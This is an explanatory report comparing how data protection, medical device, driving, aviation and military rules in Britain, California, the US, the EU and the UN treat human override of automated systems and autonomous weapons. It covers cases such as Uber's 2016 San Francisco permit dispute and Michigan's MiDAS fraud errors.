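Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so a future government could count a form of review that rarely changes a decision.

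Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The provisions generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

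The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the draft lists criteria for meaningful review. One is that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO also says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because the designers finish before any real case arrives. An employer therefore can't claim that people took part in rejecting a candidate just because its managers chose the pass mark.

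In recruitment, whether a human is meaningfully involved can depend on which decision one examines. Edwin Coe, another law firm, treats software that screens CVs as a clear example of automated decision-making. Suppose a program discards 900 of 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully interviews people from the remaining 100. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire but not in the 900 rejections, so describing the whole process as human-led would leave out nine-tenths of the applicants.

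The same distinction applies to the DWP's fraud checks on benefit claims. If a caseworker meaningfully reviews a flagged claim before refusing it, the refusal is outside the new rules. But the pause in payment comes before that review, so if going without the money significantly affects the claimant, the pause is itself a solely automated decision, and the DWP must give the claimant the safeguards for it.

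The 2025 Act probably makes a nominal override less valuable to organisations. Under the old Article 22, a firm without one of the three grounds could not automate a significant decision, so an employee who clicked "agree" could seem to make an unlawful system lawful. Now the same employee would usually only let the firm avoid providing the safeguards. Many firms may still try to use a nominal override, and the ICO's draft impact assessment from May 2026 cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO was expected to finalise its guidance later in 2026 and must then produce a statutory code of practice.

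### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator has written its test into the definition of the technology. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the final wording, which covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation "to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. That involvement has three elements, and the reviewer must meet all of them:

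- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output together with other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer does not meet all three conditions and the decision is significant, such as one about a loan, a home or a job, the business must notify people before using the technology and explain its use on request. In most cases it must also let them opt out. If the reviewer meets all three, the technology is outside the definition and none of these duties apply. Meeting the conditions therefore matters more to the business than it would in Britain, where it would still owe people many of the same explanations under general data protection law.

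The definition does not depend on how technically sophisticated the system is. One commenter asked the regulator to put artificial intelligence back into the definition. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the regulator's published replies, explains that the rules already cover AI when a business uses it in this way. A simple spreadsheet can qualify if it rejects tenants automatically, and a neural network does not qualify if a letting manager properly analyses its score.

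Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by supplying a score that the person used as a key factor. If a manager studied the score, read the rest of the file and gave the score most weight, the technology would have been regulated under those drafts, but the manager's review takes it out of the final definition.

The final test can also produce a different answer from the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose a lender has an accurate scoring system and conscientious staff who read every file and agree with the score 99 times out of 100. The review meets California's three requirements, so the technology is outside the rules. In Europe, a rejected applicant could cite that rate of agreement as evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score. California's test depends on how the reviewer reached the decision, whereas the CJEU relied heavily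 on how often the decision followed the score.

The second element, analysis, may be difficult to prove. A job description shows the reviewer's authority and training records show their knowledge, but there is evidence of analysis only if the business records it. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would help. Businesses must comply with these duties from 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint, a privacy software company, so nobody has yet seen how the regulator will enforce them.

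### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, a program that helps diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device, and its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe before selling it. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that advises health professionals from this category if it meets four criteria. The first three are that the software does not analyse medical images or certain signals, that it works with ordinary medical information, and that it supports or advises a health professional.

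The fourth criterion concerns override. The maker must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them when treating a particular patient. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), reprints and interprets this wording.

Suppose a program recommends that a doctor halve the dose of a drug. If it shows the patient's kidney results, the guideline it used and how the guideline applies to those results, the doctor can check the recommendation and may well disagree. If it shows only the new dose, the doctor can still refuse to prescribe it, but has no way of knowing whether to. Only the first version of the program can qualify for the exclusion, even though the doctor has the same authority to override either one.

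The test is whether the maker designed the software so that doctors can check its advice. If a hospital's staff accepted every recommendation without looking at the explanation, that would not obviously make the software a device. The AI Act also relies on intended purpose, but the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to that purpose, while Congress made the doctor's ability to check the advice part of it.

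Software that fails another criterion doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even if a doctor can check its output. A program that looks for tumours in a scan is still a device even if it marks the suspicious area and a radiologist can examine the same scan. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either, because the statute requires that the advice go to a health professional.

According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 guidance adds that the agency will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A detailed explanation is of little use to an emergency doctor who has to act within a minute. It will therefore be harder for a sepsis alarm for emergency departments to qualify than for a program that advises on long-term blood pressure treatment,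 even if both explain their recommendations equally well.

The FDA has relaxed its approach in other respects. It used to accept only software that offered a list of options, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other criteria. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from narrowing the choice to suggesting one course of action. The software's legal category stays the same, because the FDA is only declining to enforce the rules. Automation bias may be a greater danger with a single recommendation, because the doctor only has to approve it rather than choose between options.

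Developers have also found it hard to explain the basis for a recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the disclosures in the 2022 guidance seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because developers did not want to reveal proprietary information. Modern machine learning makes this harder, because a model that weighs thousands of features may have no explanation that is both short and accurate. A plausible but inaccurate explanation would make the doctor more confident in the recommendation without helping them check it.

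### Who is driving at each level

SAE, a professional body that writes technical standards for vehicles, divides automated driving into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels have no legal force of their own, but lawmakers and manufacturers often refer to them. The important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3.

| Level | What the car does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
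|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly assists | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Does not have to take over |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Does not have to take over |

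Levels 0 to 2 are driver support. SAE tells drivers in its chart of the levels that they "must constantly supervise these support features" and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. From Level 3 upwards, the car drives itself whenever the feature is on, even if someone is sitting behind the wheel.

Level 2 and Level 3 cars differ in whether the driver has to watch the road and notice trouble. The driver can override the software by grabbing the wheel in a Level 2 car and in most Level 3 cars. But a Level 2 driver must spot the stalled lorry that the software has missed, while a Level 3 driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. The danger in Level 3 is that the signal comes too late.

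The manufacturer's design determines the level, so the driver's behaviour doesn't change it. A Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep and stops providing the supervision that its safety depends on. Engineers often put a trained person in the driver's seat when they test a prototype designed to drive itself. Under SAE's standard, it would be incorrect to call such a car Level 2 merely because that person supervises it.

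### Uber's cars in San Francisco

Uber made almost exactly that argument in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its self-driving technology. California required companies to get a permit before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* quotes the state's definition, which covered vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. Uber said its cars could not do that, because each needed someone behind the wheel to monitor it and intervene. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, told reporters that the regulation "doesn't apply to us" (Fortune, 2016).

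Brian Soublet, chief counsel of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), had already objected on 14 December, the day Uber announced the service. Etopia News (2016) reproduces his letter to Levandowski, which said that Uber was clearly "intending to test its autonomous vehicle technology" on California's roads. Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal* quotes another passage, in which he said that the launch was illegal only because Uber had no permit. On 16 December the California Attorney General's office demanded that Uber remove the cars immediately.

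The definition's wording gave Uber some support, since software that could not yet drive safely without a person watching could fairly be said to lack the capability it described. But that reading would have made the permit system pointless. Testing permits required a trained driver in the seat, ready to take over, so every company that followed the rules could have argued that it didn't need a permit. Twenty other companies had obtained permits, covering 130 cars. The argument would also have been strongest for the least capable prototypes, because a car that needs constant intervention clearly cannot drive unmonitored.

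Permit holders also had to report accidents and tell the DMV each year how often their drivers had taken back control. Under Uber's interpretation, the driver's ability to override the system would have exempted the company from reporting how often drivers did so.

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because it had issued them improperly to vehicles not marked as test vehicles, and Uber stopped the service (Schneider, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016). In March 2017 the company announced that it would apply for the permit after all (Fortune, *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California*, 2017). No court ruled on the definition, so the outcome shows only how the regulator understood its rules and that Uber chose to comply.

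If the category depends on what the maker designed the car to do, as it did in this dispute and does under SAE's approach, a company can still describe very capable software as driver support, tell customers to keep watching, and remain at Level 2. The regulator then has to judge whether the description is honest. That was easy with Uber because it had advertised its cars as self-driving.

### Aircraft systems that nobody can override

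The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI in aviation by the relationship between the system and its users. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes four levels. Level 0 covers automation with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems help people gather information or decide, and Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with limited or no real-time human intervention.

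The agency's roadmap for AI also divides Level 3 by whether a person can override the system's decisions and actions. In a Level 3A system a person can, and in a Level 3B system nobody can. The roadmap is unusual among these schemes in using the possibility of override itself as the boundary. A system can fall under 3A even if no one watches it continuously, because the category requires only that a person be able to override it.

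A Level 3B system isn't necessarily more dangerous than a 3A system. One reason to build one is to keep an aircraft safe when its crew can no longer oversee it. Suppose a pilot collapses and software takes over the landing. If the controls still responded to every input, the pilot's weight on the stick could interfere. Removing the override might then save the passengers, but it would also prevent a pilot who recovered from correcting the software's mistakes.

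EASA's levels have mattered in practice mainly because the agency has been ready to regulate only some of them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 prepares the industry for requirements on Level 1 and Level 2 systems and links them to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 appears so far in a separate concept paper, which EASA released for comment. A manufacturer that wants approval soon therefore has a reason to keep a person overseeing the system, whether or not that person makes it safer.

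### Formal power and actual review

A reviewer can have the formal power to override without ever examining a case. The tests differ in whether that is enough.

| Test | Power or ability required | Is actual review required? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | Yes, and others' heavy reliance on a score can make the score the decision |
| UK Article 22A | Training and understanding, in the ICO's draft | Yes, involvement must be meaningful |
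| California privacy rules | Knowledge and authority | Yes, of the output and other relevant information |
| FDA exclusion | A real opportunity to check the basis | No |
| SAE Level 2 | Ability to steer and brake | The driver must supervise, but failing to do so doesn't change the level |
| EASA Level 3A | Ability to override | No |

The three data protection tests require the most of the human reviewer, and California's is the most explicit about what the reviewer does. The FDA's test falls in the middle. It does not require the doctor to read the explanation, but it excludes software that gives the doctor nothing useful to read or no time to read it. EASA's distinction within Level 3 is the most formal. Under California's testing permit, a monitoring driver does not change the category.

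Much of this difference comes from timing. The FDA and EASA have to classify a product before people use it, so they can assess its design but cannot observe how people use it in practice. A data protection regulator usually examines decisions that an organisation has already made. It can ask for logs, interview staff and count how many refusals followed the score, which lets it test whether people actually reviewed the decisions. But an organisation may not know for certain whether its review meets the test until someone investigates.

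Even the strictest of these tests doesn't require the reviewer to be good at finding errors. If a letting manager in California understands the score, studies every file and has full authority, she meets all three elements and the software falls outside the rules, even if she misses most of the applicants it wrongly rejected.

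## How military doctrine treats override

Under US Department of Defense policy, an override does not change a weapon's category, but it is one of several conditions for avoiding a review by senior officials. China has proposed a ban that would not cover any weapon a person can stop. A United Nations expert group's working text at one time classified weapons with only token human input as autonomous, but the group later dropped that sentence.

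### Who selects the target

The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

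A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself in flight, as long as an operator decides what to attack. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch also qualify, if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The definition does not require that anyone be able to call such a missile back, so a semi-autonomous weapon can be harder to override after launch than an autonomous one.

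The operator's choice can also go out of date. A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks, for example, not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends after a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it's unclear whether an operator selected those targets, and so whether the swarm is still a semi-autonomous weapon.

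The Pentagon's definition of operator-supervised weapons sets a higher standard for override than most civilian rules, because operators must be able to stop the weapon before it does "unacceptable" damage. A stop switch that works only after the weapon has hit an airliner would not meet this standard. But the Pentagon does not define "unacceptable", and the standard applies to what the design allows, so a weapon can meet it even if its operators rarely notice mistakes.

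The directive does not require autonomous weapons to be operator-supervised. Its general requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might do that by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. According to Just Security, US diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. The directive does require clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. It also incorporates the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither provision sets a time limit for deactivation or disengagement.

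### The exemption from senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intended.

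An operator-supervised weapon avoids this review if its intended use meets four further conditions:

- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence.
- It intercepts attacks that leave very little time to respond or that arrive in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

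A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets are also exempt, with or without a supervisor.

Both exemptions from senior review that allow lethal force require human override, but override alone never qualifies a weapon for them. A supervised weapon that the Army used to hunt tanks behind enemy lines would need the review however quickly an operator could stop it. There is a reasonable case for treating missile defence differently, because the people on board will probably die if the weapon waits for approval.

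Exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review, and the department's acquisition rules must require programmes to document why they qualify. The exemption removes only the extra approval by senior officials. That makes it much narrower than California's privacy test, where adequate human review takes the technology outside the rules. In their review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic mistakenly describe the exempt defensive weapons as semi-autonomous, which suggests that supervision changes how the weapons are classified.

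The exemption's practical effect is unclear. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", so a weapon may go unreviewed even if it doesn't qualify for an exemption.

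### The ship's gun, in 2012 and 2023

The Phalanx gun fits the main exemption closely. It is autonomous in automatic mode, but the crew can stop it, it fires at missiles and aircraft, and it protects a ship with people on board. The table, which leaves out waivers, shows how the answer changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review in 2012? | Senior review in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
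| The gun can only recommend firing, and a sailor pulls the trigger | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| The gun fires at missiles and the crew can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No | No |
| The gun fires at missiles and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| The gun defends an uncrewed ship and a supervisor ashore can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | No |
| The crew can stop the gun, but it also selects people as targets | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | Yes |

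The uncrewed ship would have needed the review in 2012 because the US Department of Defense then limited the exemption to defending "manned" installations and platforms. The 2023 change extended the exemption to uncrewed ships, where the original justification is weaker. If the gun fails to fire, the Navy loses a ship but no sailors, so it could more easily accept the risk of waiting for a person's approval. A mistaken shot at a civilian aircraft would be just as deadly as one from a crewed ship.

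Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the new exemption. He gave the example of a robotic dog that carries supplies near enemy tanks with an autonomous cannon on its back. The cannon could count as defensive, so it would not need senior approval as long as it aimed at equipment. But tanks usually have people inside, and neither the 2012 wording nor the 2023 wording protects them. The 2012 text excluded "selecting humans as targets," and the 2023 text requires materiel targets.

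The 2023 version also exempts networked defence, in which the weapon and the supervisor are in different places. Breaking Defense concludes that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. That would save lives if an enemy jammed the network before an attack, but it could kill the wrong people if the weapon had misidentified its target, as Patriot missile batteries did in 2003.

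The glossary gives some reason to doubt that interpretation. Operators must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and the department lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If nobody can stop the weapon after the connection is lost, the weapon arguably does not meet the definition of operator-supervised and should not have the exemption. A programme could reply that the definition concerns the design, which included an override, even though the enemy disabled it. The department could settle this by stating what a networked weapon must do when it loses contact with its supervisor.

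The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and engage new targets by itself. The 2023 version's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons omits this requirement. Instead, the exemption excludes any weapon with a mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. This covers planned autonomy but is less explicit about what happens when the operator's connection fails.

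Among the smaller changes, the 2023 directive dropped a 2012 rule against waiving legal review, although the military services have a separate duty to arrange legal reviews. According to Human Rights Watch, the department also deleted several uses of "control", and an official said the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The revised directive is stricter in requiring a new review when a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets takes it beyond the earlier approval. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described the revisions as "relatively minor". That description understates the changes for supervised weapons, because the exemption now covers weapons with no people nearby to protect and no supervisor nearby to intervene.

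### A drone that waits for permission

The American defence company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which Just Security says can carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to attack. Operators therefore reportedly approve each attack, even though the drone can operate with a human only supervising it.

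Such a drone seems to fit two definitions at once. It is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without an operator, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. That describes well how the drone behaves on a given mission, but it doesn't settle whether the drone needs a senior review.

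The 2023 text partly addresses this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review unless its intended use is exempt, and a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no intended autonomous mode. An attack drone with a switch marked "autonomous" therefore needs the review even if the Army orders its soldiers never to use the switch. The drone becomes exempt if the manufacturer removes the autonomous mode and makes the software require consent.

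It is less clear how the directive applies if the software could act alone but neither the manufacturer nor the Army intends to let it. A programme office could truthfully say that the drone has no intended autonomous mode, even if an engineer could create one by changing a single setting. To prevent such a change, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. That rule will be hardest to maintain in combat, when jamming stops the operator's consent from reaching the drone and the unit has an obvious reason to let it continue alone. The waiver for urgent military need could also quickly make the change lawful under the directive.

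Even when the drone waits for consent, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum for how carefully the operator must choose. An operator who studies the video for five minutes and one who accepts every suggestion within a second have both selected a target. The hasty operator might breach the separate duty to use the weapon with appropriate care, but the drone would remain semi-autonomous.

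### Changes under way in Washington

The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that President Trump was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, the presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. No reissued directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 version apparently still applies.

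The Pentagon also updated its targeting doctrine, which guides how forces choose what to attack, in April 2026. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents, says that AI will have a more important role in that process. Because this evidence is second-hand, it is a poor basis for conclusions about how much checking the doctrine requires.

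But the directive governs weapon systems, so a larger role for AI in targeting would expose a weakness in it. Suppose software at a headquarters produces a list of 50 buildings, an officer approves all 50, and aircraft attack them with guided bombs. The bombs are semi-autonomous because an officer selected the targets. They stay in that category even if the officer checked nothing and the software effectively made the choice. Just Security points out that it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fit in the Pentagon's definitions.

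Congress is considering a more direct requirement in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to allow human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

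Under the directive, an override that works in time helps a defensive weapon qualify for an exemption. The Senate draft would write the existing review process into law and require some means of intervention, which is closer to how the EU AI Act treats override. If both rules applied, exempt and non-exempt weapons alike would have a means of intervention, so the exemption would depend on a weapon's defensive purpose and on whether the operator could stop it before it did unacceptable damage.

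The requirement could be difficult to apply to weapons that operate where radio signals cannot reach them. Russia's V2U drone, which Just Security cites as an example of an autonomous weapon, can reportedly find and attack targets without any connection to an operator. Operators of a similar US drone would have trouble supervising or terminating its operation after launch. Its developers might argue that a timer that disarms the drone after 20 minutes is a method of termination, but operators could not use the timer to correct a mistake before then.

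The draft's requirement for target-selection records could be as valuable as the stop mechanism. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let investigators compare what a weapon selected with what its operators did. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December, so none of these requirements is law.

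### China's five traits

China has proposed giving the ability to stop a weapon much more weight. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
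- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Once it has started, there is no way to terminate its operation.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China suggests a treaty banning systems with all five characteristics, modelled on the ban on blinding laser weapons. A weapon with only four would remain outside the ban. Suppose an army releases a drone that attacks everyone it detects, learns as it goes and needs no human help, but shuts down if headquarters transmits a code. The ban would not cover this drone, because someone can terminate the operation and so it lacks the third characteristic.

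The code wouldn't have to work well, because the third characteristic is that there is "no way" to terminate the operation. A drone that headquarters could usually stop only after it had killed several people would lack that characteristic. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter, because the operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

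The drone would not be acceptable under China's proposal either, so it belongs in neither category. Acceptable weapons must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them "at any time", and they must comply with the principles of humanitarian law, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Existing law already forbids using the drone indiscriminately, but China's proposed ban would not restrict it further.

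Gerald Mako makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that requiring all five characteristics excludes a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing, and that the approach favours supervision over human approval of each attack. China kept the five-characteristic requirement in its contributions to the UN talks through 2025.

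A narrow ban would require armed forces to give up very little, because few would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of its target. Such a weapon is nearly as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The ban could still have some value if it were the only one the major powers would accept. China describes its list as open to additions and encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and learning.

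### When weak supervision counts as none

Human Rights Watch took almost the opposite position in 2012, arguing that a weapon under weak enough human supervision is in effect operating without a person and should count as fully autonomous. On this view, a stop button might keep a weapon out of the fully autonomous class when a supervisor is watching one slow vehicle, but the same button would not when the supervisor is watching 200 fast drones.

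This approach deals better with nominal overrides than China's, but it is harder to apply. Supervision weakens gradually as weapons get faster, supervisors take on more of them or connections deteriorate, so any threshold would be partly arbitrary. This approach could also cover defensive weapons that most people would want to keep. The Phalanx crew has very little time to intervene, so its supervision is weak by almost any measure. In its review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch accepted that the exemption for such defences "may be legitimate", but objected that the Pentagon can still approve autonomous weapons that target people.

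For a while, the UN talks adopted a version of this idea. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks progressed.

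*Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the disarmament group Article 36, reprints an early version of the rolling text. That version described an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the Pentagon does, then extended the description to weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without human involvement and judgement appropriate to the context. Article 36 supported this extension because it would help prevent governments from exploiting a loophole.

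If a targeting system shows an operator a new target every few seconds, and the operator presses "accept" each time without looking, the system would be an autonomous weapon under the July 2024 text because the operator's input is nominal. European data protection regulators take roughly the same approach to automated decisions when they don't count an employee who routinely applies the computer's result as human involvement.

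The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contains the sentence. It covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target with no operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". It closes one loophole, because setting the target's parameters in advance does not take a weapon outside the description. But a government could now argue that pressing "accept" is an intervention, and that the whole text, including its prohibitions, therefore does not apply to the system. Journalists' reports about Israel's Lavender targeting system suggest that hasty approval is a realistic concern.

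An opponent could reasonably answer that a person who presses a button without looking takes no part in identifying or selecting anything, but the July 2024 text would have made that argument unnecessary.

### Deactivation in the UN text

The experts treated the ability to switch a weapon off as a safeguard that did not change the weapon's category. In July 2024, the measures for limiting a weapon's operation included ensuring that a human operator could deactivate it after activation "and/or" that it had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The December 2025 text still allows either option. It adds that deactivation must be possible "in a timely manner", but no longer specifies a human operator.

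The word "or" means a government could comply without providing any override. A sea drone that sinks itself after six hours would satisfy the measure even if nobody could contact it during that time. A self-destruct mechanism limits how long a malfunctioning weapon remains dangerous, but it cannot respond when a fishing boat enters the area. Article 36 welcomed the measure in 2024 but warned governments not to treat such mechanisms as a solution in themselves.

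The wording around the measure also became weaker. The 2024 text prohibited weapons that operated "without appropriate control or human judgement" and stated that countries "must" take the listed measures. By December 2025, the text no longer included that separate prohibition. It described human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and stated that countries "should" ensure them through the measures.

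In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to another deletion from the draft, the requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. The requirement matters directly to override because an operator who does not know what a weapon should do will struggle to recognise when to stop it. It was back in the draft by the final session. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged governments to keep both that requirement and the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

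### The September report and the November conference

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records in den Bosch calling the agreement "a monumental result". He said it included a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for exercising both.

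Austria's delegate was less satisfied. He told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, many of them partly fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. The 1 September draft is therefore weak evidence that the adopted text kept the deactivation measure in the same form.

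Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control. Russia supported human control in principle but wanted each state to decide its form. Under Russia's approach, a government could choose approval for one weapon, supervision for another and a self-destruct timer for a third, and no outside body would judge whether those choices were adequate.

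The experts' report then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to begin negotiations based on the group's text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority at the conference initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but his account details how the wording changed.

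By about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Any state can therefore block a future agreement within the CCW, including one that restores the sentence on nominal human input.

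## Arguments for and against giving regulatory credit for override

A rule gives regulatory credit for override when it lightens an organisation's duties because a person can reject, change or stop what an AI system does. The credit can be small, as with the Pentagon's exemption from senior review, or it can take the system outside the rule entirely, as with California's privacy test. The case for credit starts from the plausible idea that a system is less dangerous if somebody can correct it.

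### Catching errors

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence for that idea. Its MiDAS software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, if nobody answered, began taking money from wages and tax refunds. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 per cent of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a person had reviewed.

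The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. A process that is wrong in 44% of its accusations also still needs a great deal of regulation. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. This made review a duty without relieving the agency of any others.

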